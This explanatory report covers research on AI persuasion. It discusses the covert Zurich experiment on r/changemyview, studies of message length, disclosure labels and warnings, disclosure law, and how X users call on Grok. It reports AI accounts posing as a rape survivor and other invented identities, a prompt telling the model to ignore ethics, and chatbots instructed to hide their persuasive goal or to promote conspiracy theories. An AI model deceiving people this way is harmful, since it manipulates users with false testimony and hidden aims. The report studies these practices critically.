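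This comparison is much tougher for the human side, but the raters were guessing what would persuade somebody else. They may have picked replies they liked, since a majority of them agreed with 92 of the LLM's replies and only 66 of the human ones. The human comments were also at a disadvantage because a rater could see a remark from the middle of a conversation without the rest. When a commenter earned a delta after several exchanges, the data included all their earlier comments from that conversation.

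The study's other results also suggest that the replies raters prefer are not necessarily the ones that earn deltas. Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to detect social signals in the text, such as whether a comment conveyed knowledge or expressed trust in the poster. Human comments that earned a delta conveyed knowledge and pointed to shared interests or outlooks more often than those that didn't. The LLMs' replies did both less often than the successful human comments, but they almost always expressed trust, often with the phrase that gave the study its title. Raters therefore preferred replies that less often showed the two qualities most closely linked to deltas on the forum.

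### What the accounts wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label all 1,532 comments and checked samples of the labels by hand. The comments varied little in length, and half were between 200 and 256 words.

In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a personal history. An AI wrote the comments, so all these claims were false. Some were ordinary, such as working in tech. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes more serious ones. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another wrote as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence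 shelter.

The LLM evidently invented identities even without a profile of the poster. If the three conditions were equal in size, about 511 of the 1,532 comments were personalised, but 657 claimed an identity. At least 146 of those must therefore have come from the other two conditions, where the LLM had no information about the poster beyond the post. These numbers don't fit The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition.

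Of the 1,532 comments, 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research reports, 65% to personal experience, and only 4% to formal credentials. Nearly all (93%) disagreed with the poster or corrected something, and 73% agreed with or conceded something, so at least 1,009 comments (66%) must have done both.

Human commenters on the forum argue differently, according to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. Most human counter-arguments contain no appeal to authority, and those that do tend to rely more on personal experience than on outside sources. Agreement and disagreement are about equally common. These findings come from other threads, so some of the contrast could reflect different subjects or methods. Jaidka and Ahmed call for comparing the AI comments with human comments in the same threads.

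An outside source can improve a debate if it is real and relevant, but the labels show only that a comment referred to one. The labels also give some reason to doubt the quality of the reasoning. 44% of the comments used a vivid or recent case as evidence of how common something was, and 20% drew a general conclusion from a few examples. Human comments may well have the same faults, but the study has no figures for them.

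The archive also can't show which of these tactics worked. It doesn't identify the condition behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. The accounts may have succeeded mostly through good arguments, or partly through false testimony that readers had no reason to doubt. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about openly labelled chatbots, which can cite a law just as well but can't convincingly claim to have survived a rape.

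No one measured how the AI accounts' comments affected the discussions around them, including whether human users wrote more or less or made better arguments. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so readers apparently liked many of the comments.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers had submitted the project to a university ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Although r/changemyview forbids undisclosed AI comments,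 the researchers went ahead without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit.

In their prompt to the LLM that profiled the posters, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and told the model not to "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". 404 Media published the prompt in *Reddit Issuing ‘Formal Legal Demands’ Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Everything the LLM read was public, but people who mention their town in one forum and their politics in another don't necessarily expect a stranger to combine the two and use them in an argument. The researchers replied that they had used only broad characteristics. The moderators countered that the plan was originally to make arguments based on values, and that the change to personalised arguments had never gone through a further ethics review.

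The researchers' main defence was that the experiment would have been impossible with consent, because people behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them, and the operator of a real influence campaign would not warn anybody. They argued that earlier studies had mostly tested paid participants in artificial settings. They also pointed out that users of this forum ask for counter-arguments, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm.

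The argument about realism justifies not asking each poster for permission, which would have defeated the purpose, but it doesn't explain why the team couldn't consult the moderators. In the forum post that Ho quotes, the moderators wrote that they would have refused. The argument also depends on how much researchers could learn from the experiment. Controlled experiments had already found that AI could persuade at least as well as most people, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney pointed out in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). There was still no reliable measurement in a natural setting, and for that the team needed comparable human comments. The team could have written some without inventing any identities, though this would have taken time.

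The check for harm is harder to defend. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reported that one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Atlantic found another arguing that the "controlled demolition" theory of the September 11 attacks had some merit. The reviewers had also accepted comments from an account posing as a rape survivor.

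OpenAI had also tested persuasion with material from r/changemyview, but it used a downloaded copy of the posts and recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This method lets researchers compare human and AI arguments directly without posting on the forum. The drawback, as in Dönmez and Falenska's study, is that it measures testers' judgments instead of whether the original poster changed their mind.

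The university's ethics commission considered the risks to participants, such as trauma, to be minimal, but critics were at least as concerned about harm to the forum. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had left most other social media because of its hostility, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, though he thought the researchers meant well. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), added that the accounts had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated,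 and that such scandals give companies an excuse to restrict legitimate research. These harms are plausible, but nobody has measured whether trust or participation on the forum fell.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, to inform the community. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. When the researchers refused, the moderators filed a complaint with the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

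The university changed its position under this pressure. Its ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project offered important insights. Within days of the announcement on the forum, the university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities before a study began. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. One of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

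Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, which is consistent with the 21 shadow bans. Alpert and Adams ask why the other 13 could continue for months. Those 13 did most of the persuading, and the researchers say no user ever suggested that an AI had written their comments. Reddit has since said that it is improving its detection tools and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), doing more to verify that users are human.

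Other researchers have also experimented on Reddit users without consent, but with much less at stake. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave users awards for their contributions. Some introduced themselves as bots, while others posed as a longtime reader of the site. Users could be wrong about who had given them an award, whereas those on r/changemyview could change their minds about sexual violence because of something that never happened. The researchers in the award experiment call their deception mild and plan to reveal the accounts in a public Reddit post when the study appears.

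## Persuasion experiments on length, secrecy and disclosure

The Zurich accounts hid that an AI was writing, and they almost always posted just one comment per thread. In most experiments on AI persuasion, by contrast, a paid volunteer has a private conversation with a chatbot, often for ten minutes or more, and the chatbot argues for one side throughout. A reply in a public thread is usually shorter, people can scroll past it, and they may not know what wrote it or why. Several recent experiments varied the length of the messages, how openly the chatbot argued, or what people knew about it, so they give some idea of which results would carry over to public threads.

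### Length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question with an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. Ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' agreement by 4.7 percentage points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted it by about 12.9 points, 4.6 more than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

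For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited the AI in some conversations to the debaters' usual message length and speed, with a target of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.6.

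| Persuader | Words per message | Words per conversation | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | about 1,900 | about 37 | 13.9 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | about 350 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 280 | about 5 | 9.7 |

The words per conversation are the average message length multiplied by the average number of messages. The 13.9 points for the unlimited AI come from the first two experiments only, which is why the figure is slightly higher than 12.9.

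Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. However, the number of claims can't fully explain the lead, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

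This distinction matters on a forum, where human commenters can spend an hour looking up figures and then paste in a prepared argument. People in the experiment could do neither, because the software blocked pasting and didn't let them type while they waited for an answer. On a forum, an AI should therefore lose much of its speed advantage in any single comment, although it can still reply in far more threads than a person could.

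Length is a tighter limit. Half of the Zurich comments had between 200 and 256 words, not much shorter than one of the unlimited AI's messages, but that AI sent each person six or seven messages. A single comment of 230 words is shorter than even the slowed AI's side of a whole conversation, so it has no room for 37 claims. The slowed AI is probably the better guide to how persuasive a forum comment can be, which would put a good AI comment about level with a skilled human's.

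A single comment also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the fixed messages shifted opinion by about 7 points, or roughly two thirds as much as a conversation. That is still a large effect for one message, at least on people who read it.

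The effects also fade. In the earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of the shift from a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In their fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7p more. Several months later, when participants received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

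### Evidence, true and false

Experiments on conspiracy theories support the claim that chatbots persuade mainly through the information they give. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An LLM condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed the statement with an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

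The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Presenting it as a debate made no clear difference, and neither did instructing the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. The only change that made a clear difference was requiring the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. Belief then fell by just 3.81 points.

Halving the AI's output, from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, did not detectably weaken its effect of about 14 points. The result for the slowed AI may differ because it wrote only about 350 words. The subject may also matter, since one strong piece of counterevidence can undermine a factual belief, whereas opinions on a policy often rest on many separate considerations, so further claims may continue to help.

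In a second experiment, a single AI-written message that addressed the participant's own reasons also substantially reduced belief in the theory. This is encouraging for public corrections, because a chatbot in a thread can respond to the reasons given in the original post. However, bystanders may believe the same theory for other reasons, which a reply tailored to the poster could fail to address.

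Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their conversation partner had made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued for or against it. The LLMs could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the ones promoting the theory as more informative and collaborative.

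Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, and later corrections reversed the damage. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved considerably when the model argued against a conspiracy theory but changed little when it argued for one. If real posts follow the same pattern, people persuaded of a conspiracy theory would spread it less than the change in their private beliefs suggests.

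### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people set out to discuss a topic with a partner who kept to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that argued only when its topic came up naturally. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used this custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it without revealing that it had been set up to do so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

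Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes are spread), and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. These are changes in the share of people who choose one answer, so they are not comparable with the shifts in average agreement that Hackenburg and colleagues report.

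Open persuasion most likely worked better than hidden persuasion because people received more of it. The two versions differed in much more than secrecy, so it would be wrong to attribute the gap to openness itself. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message and then accept it. An assigned conversation guarantees that people receive the message, but most people probably don't ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy very often.

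Suppose the policy came up for only one user in ten, and that the hidden argument moved each of those users as much as an open conversation would have. The average shift over everyone would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the measured effect. In that case, secrecy would not have made the chatbot any less persuasive. If the policy came up for half the users, each of them would have moved by only about 0.07, and the hidden arguments would have been weak. Both possibilities are consistent with the measured average.

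A chatbot that has to hide its purpose will probably also make weaker arguments. It can't keep returning to the subject, so it will usually make fewer claims than one that argues openly for several turns. Some of its effect in the second week may also have faded by the eighth.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion because there is no evidence of these systems persuading people outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. The second argument is weaker, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, as it was for the users of r/changemyview.

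A chatbot has better opportunities to persuade in a public thread than as a private assistant. Whoever operates the account can look for posts about an economic policy and have the chatbot comment on them, whereas with a private assistant the subject has to come up in conversation first. But readers can skip the comment, and most will spend much less time on it than the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

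Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to change their minds, while users of r/changemyview expected persuasion but not AI. It therefore matters whether a disclosure reveals the use of AI or the intent to persuade.

### Labels that identify the AI

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of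 error from −1.73 to +1.96, so a large reduction is very unlikely. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

This experiment is the closest of the group to a forum comment, because participants read a single message rather than having a conversation. Many people also learned something new from the labels, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. But the conditions favoured the AI. It was labelled an expert, the policies weren't very divisive, and the messages relied on evidence, which readers can judge without knowing the author. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages written to sound human. If harbour_dad's comment were labelled, readers would know that the father and the bakery didn't exist, which would leave little of the argument.

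Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in a live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Their agreement with the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. The label gave participants little new information, because 98% to 99% of them in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result doesn't extend to labels in social media feeds, where people may not know what produced a post.

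An AI label may even make people more receptive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently see no point in arguing with a machine whose position they think is fixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to opposing views when they believed the message came from an AI.

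In a public thread, the drop in counter-arguments could matter as much as the persuasion. If people don't bother to contradict a labelled chatbot, bystanders will read its claims without the objections that a human's comment would have drawn. That reluctance could be why Grok's posts drew fewer direct replies in the @GrokSet comparison, but people may also have less to say once a chatbot has answered their question.

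### Disclosing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its use of facts and evidence, and the instruction to conceal its goal. The shift was 6.3 points, about half that in the other two groups, although the chatbot was identical. Participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and considered the campaign's methods less acceptable. It isn't clear which part of the card had this effect. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal could put people off more than the goal does.

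A much less specific warning may be enough to reduce AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants before a conversation with an AI that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. Adding which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

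The 48% figure averages the percentage reductions from many separate comparisons, in which the shift without a warning varied a lot. Measured in points, the warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 on average, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who received no warning. The warnings helped by either measure, but "about half" may be too optimistic for topics on which the AI is very persuasive.

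Disclosing an AI's purpose doesn't always reduce persuasion. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and it still reduced their belief in conspiracy theories about as much as before. Perhaps people who hear strong evidence about a factual question care less about why they are hearing it. The AI also had no campaign behind it and no instruction to hide anything. However, the group had only 132 people, and the researchers had planned for at least 150 per group to reliably detect a halving of the effect. A smaller reduction could easily have gone unnoticed.

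Warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made its corrections 28% less persuasive. Warned participants pushed back more and were less receptive, much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but here the chatbot was correcting an error. A platform that attached a general warning to every chatbot reply might therefore weaken good corrections along with propaganda. Orchinik and Rand tested only contested political questions, so their results don't show whether their warning would weaken corrections.

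All the experiments on warnings used private conversations. In a thread, people might not notice or read the warning, or might start ignoring it after seeing it under hundreds of comments. Forum readers who see the warning could also skip the comment altogether, which these experiments couldn't measure because participants had to exchange several messages with the chatbot.

### Disclosure law

The main European rule, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that providers must give this information at the first interaction. Organisations that use AI must also label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Most duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).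 A third duty is to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had a grace period for this duty until 2 December 2026, according to Dastra, a compliance company. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

These rules resemble the labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested, so they will probably do little to make an openly labelled chatbot less persuasive. They could do more against covert accounts, but someone who creates a false identity to influence a debate is unlikely to label it. A platform or regulator would have to find the account before it could enforce the rules.

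California's bot law, as passed in 2018, also concerns identity but covers much less. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot. The law would not cover Harbour_dad's comments about a street closure unless they were meant to sell something or affect an election.

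Neither law requires a chatbot to disclose its purpose. The closest model is a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to label political ads, name the sponsor and explain the main criteria for any targeting based on personal data. It doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to them. Because an operator could lie about a chatbot's purpose, they argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

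## Grok on X: who calls it into threads, and for what

Users on X bring Grok into a thread by tagging it, whereas in the persuasion experiments researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot. Most of these users want information or a fact-check, but many want help in an argument. Very few people see a typical answer, but the answers together reach a large audience.

### From a tag to a public reply

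A user writes "@grok" and a question, usually in reply to somebody else's post. Grok, which can draw on current posts on X, answers in the same thread from its own account. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that half of the answers arrived within 2.7 minutes. But only about 62% of the posts that tag Grok get an answer, according to Mei and colleagues. Usage limits, which are tighter for people who don't pay, may explain some of the unanswered posts, and some posts probably mention Grok without asking it anything.

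X also has a button on each post that opens a separate chat with Grok, so a user who tags Grok instead is choosing to ask in public. If Tomas uses the button to check Maya's claim about shop sales, she never finds out. If he tags Grok, Maya and anyone else in the thread can see that he doubts her, read the answer and dispute it. Tomas also has to consider how his question makes him look.

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling Grok in the last week of August 2025. That week was unusually busy, perhaps because of a marketing video with more than 78 million views. The average over their three-month study was about 557,000 calls a day. X users write about 350 million posts a day, according to 2026 figures from Social Media Today, so roughly one post in 600 calls Grok, if the volume of calls hasn't changed much since the study.

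SpaceX, which owns X and xAI, reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*, 2026). That is about 21% of X's 550 million users. These totals also include use outside public threads. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that attributes well over half of Grok's traffic to adult content. The number of people who tag Grok in threads could therefore have changed quite differently from the total.

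### What people ask for

The two main studies cover different periods. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 calls to Grok, each with its reply, in all languages, from 7 March 2025, the day Grok became available in threads, to 28 May. Mei and colleagues collected 500 of Grok's English replies a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, spread across the hours of the day to match normal use. After losses, 41,735 interactions remained. Both teams started from Grok's replies, so neither sample includes calls Grok didn't answer.

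| | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to May 2025 | August to November 2025 |
| Languages | All | English |
| Asking for information | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| Checking a claim | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Arguing | 12.5% | 18.9% wanted support, 13.5% debated Grok |
| Humour or creative requests | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Political topics | 38.0% | 37% |
| Calls made in reply to another post | 79.8% | 93.6% |
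| Median views of Grok's reply | 44 | 20 |

Much of the difference in the first few percentages comes from how the teams counted. Suppose Ines writes, "@grok did sales rise after the last closure? I told Tomas they did." Bobek and colleagues gave each call exactly one purpose, so they would have had to choose between checking a claim and arguing. Mei and colleagues allowed several, so they could have counted the same post as both fact-checking and a request for support. Their percentages for the eleven categories add up to 156%, an average of 1.56 labels per interaction. Dividing their 51.0% for information requests by 1.56 gives about 33%, slightly below Bobek and colleagues' 36.6%. This adjustment is rough, but it shows that the higher figure is not evidence that people asked for more information in the autumn.

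The labels are also uncertain because both teams had an LLM assign them. Mei and colleagues compared the LLM's labels for 100 interactions with their own and found an agreement of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other study, two research assistants labelled the purpose of the same calls, and their agreement with each other was only 0.67. Differences of a few points between the studies therefore mean little.

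More of the calls were replies in the later study. Counting rules can't explain this, since a call's position in a thread isn't a matter of judgment. One possible reason is that people were still trying Grok out in the spring. Mei and colleagues found that users who started a thread with a call were more likely to want an opinion, something creative or information about Grok itself, whereas calls deep in a thread involved more fact-checking and argument. If the novelty wore off, calls that start a thread would have become rarer. The difference could also come from the languages covered.

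In both periods, people mostly called Grok in response to something they had read. The median delay from the start of the thread was 5.2 hours in the spring and 7.8 hours in the autumn.

*@GrokSet*, a collection of 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, shows more political use. Its most common topics include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, and users often asked Grok for a verdict. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was best on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok ranked Peter Obi slightly ahead. A fact-check could not settle that question, because the answer depends on how much weight a voter gives each quality.

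However, the threads in *@GrokSet* are probably far more popular than most. Grok's posts there averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. The collection is therefore better evidence about prominent arguments than about typical requests to Grok.

### Who calls Grok, and how often

The people who call Grok are mostly established users with small followings. Among the 31,111 callers whose profiles Mei and colleagues examined, half had 184 followers or fewer, but three quarters had posted more than 1,000 times. About 20% had verified accounts.

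Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users called Grok only once and conclude that people experiment with it widely but rarely use it intensively. But they counted only the calls in a sample, which overstates the share of people who called once. If everyone called Grok ten times and a sample included one call in ten at random, about 39% of users would appear in it once and 26% more than once. So 59% of the users in the sample would look like one-time users, although there were none. A smaller sample would overstate the share more, and this one averaged only about 2,000 calls a day.

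Although 76.8% of users appeared only once in the sample, the other 23.2% made about 45% of the calls. Of these repeat users' calls, 18.6% were classed as debate, compared with 10.3% for people who appeared once. One-time callers more often wanted to check a claim.

### How many people see the answers

Half of Grok's replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Three quarters had no likes, and 57% had no replies. Bobek and colleagues found a higher median of 44 views, but their data come from the period just after the launch and include all languages. The posts that started the threads had far more views, with a median of 39,304 in the later study, so most people who saw the original post probably never saw Grok's reply.

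This is partly because Grok answers below the caller's post, often deep in a thread and hours after most people have moved on. Callers also have far fewer followers than the people who start the threads. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource for the caller than a public intervention.

The total audience is still large. Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average during the later study, or 314,000 a day. The average reply had 147 views, far above the median. If replies in other languages were viewed as often as the English ones, all the replies together received about 46 million views a day. Many of those views must have come from the callers themselves or from people scrolling past. Even so, the median alone is a poor guide to Grok's possible influence, because a small share of the replies received most of the views.

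### Grok's roles in disputes

Mei and colleagues wanted to find out what part Grok plays in these threads. Two of them read 1,002 interactions in context and identified ten roles, based on what each user seemed to expect of Grok. An LLM then assigned one of these roles to each of the 41,735 interactions.

| Role | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Asks for information on almost anything | 34.6% |
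| Advocate | Wants backing for a claim or opinion | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Argues with Grok | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | Asks Grok to decide whether a disputed claim is true | 11.2% |
| Creative partner | Asks for stories, jokes or role play | 7.4% |
| Platform guardian | Praises Grok for correcting others, or asks it to rebuke someone | 5.3% |
| Stooge | Attacks Grok as stupid or controlled by others | 5.0% |
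| Platform insider | Asks about X or its users | 3.0% |
| Research subject | Asks Grok about itself | 1.4% |
| Advisor | Asks for advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

The advocate, adversary and truth arbiter roles together make up 42.8% of the interactions. Studies of private chatbot use find these roles much less often, since people in private chats mostly want help with writing, learning or finding information.

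Grok acts as a truth arbiter when users ask it to settle a factual dispute. Suppose Maya writes that shop sales rose by 10% after an earlier street closure, and Tomas replies that they fell. Ines, who has no firm view, asks Grok who is right. It answers that sales rose in the first year, but that the only available figures leave out shops that closed. The answer supports Maya's account of the figures but gives Tomas a reason to question them. Real requests of this kind were often about statements by public figures, rumours such as one that Donald Trump had died, or whether an image was AI-generated.

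An advocate is supposed to take the caller's side. In this version, Tomas himself tags Grok and writes, "Isn't it true that closures hurt small shops? Please explain it to her." He has already made up his mind and wants an authority to agree with him. If Grok replies that some small shops did lose customers, he can quote that sentence and ignore the rest. Mei and colleagues saw users steer Grok towards the answer they wanted. One user asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another repeatedly asked for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19.

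Grok becomes an adversary when it contradicts somebody who then argues back. If it tells Tomas that most small shops gained customers, he might answer that its source is a cycling charity. Grok could defend the figures, or look for a more recent source and correct itself. Mei and colleagues saw both reactions and noticed little sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In other cases, Grok supported one person and the others in the thread turned against it. These arguments could get unfriendly. Of the interactions that contained criticism of Grok, 78% were also debates with it.

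Users with political profiles were especially likely to want Grok as an advocate, and they often seem to use its answers against opponents. Advocacy accounted for about 31% of interactions in two groups of users, one whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism and one whose profiles dealt with conflicts over political identity.

The shares depend on how the researchers defined the roles. The advocate label describes what a user wanted, which Grok may have refused to provide. The advisor role also looks much rarer than requests for opinions and advice, which made up 12.8% of interactions when each interaction could have several labels. When each could have only one role, the LLM apparently assigned most of those requests to other roles. For example, "Who is right about the closure?" asks for an opinion but also fits the truth arbiter role.

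### Letting Grok do the correcting

Someone who thinks Maya is wrong can also tag Grok to avoid correcting her themselves. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* examined whether people who do this receive less abuse. Caramancion studied replies to false claims on five subjects: stolen elections, vaccines, immigrants and crime, climate change, and supposedly staged mass shootings. For each subject, he randomly selected ten replies in which people corrected the claim themselves and ten in which they called or quoted Grok.

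Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72%) had received at least one personal attack, such as an insult or a remark about the writer's intelligence. None of the 50 corrections that involved Grok had received one. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it might be due to how the sample was built.

A correction had to have at least one reply to be included. A direct correction normally got that reply from a person, but a call to Grok may have qualified because Grok itself answered, even if no person did. Suppose people reply to 50 out of 1,000 corrections of each kind, and 36 of those 50 replies contain an attack, so that both kinds are equally likely to provoke abuse. Only the 50 direct corrections with a reply can enter the sample, and 72% of them were attacked. If Grok answers all 1,000 calls, all of them can enter, and only 3.6% were attacked. A random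 selection of 50 calls would then contain no attacks about one time in six. So if people rarely replied to the calls, the reply requirement could have produced the whole result.

Another problem is that the Grok group included people who only asked whether a claim was true, which is gentler than writing "this is false". A polite question without Grok might have avoided abuse just as well. The people who call Grok may also be less combative than those who correct others directly, or may post when fewer people are reading.

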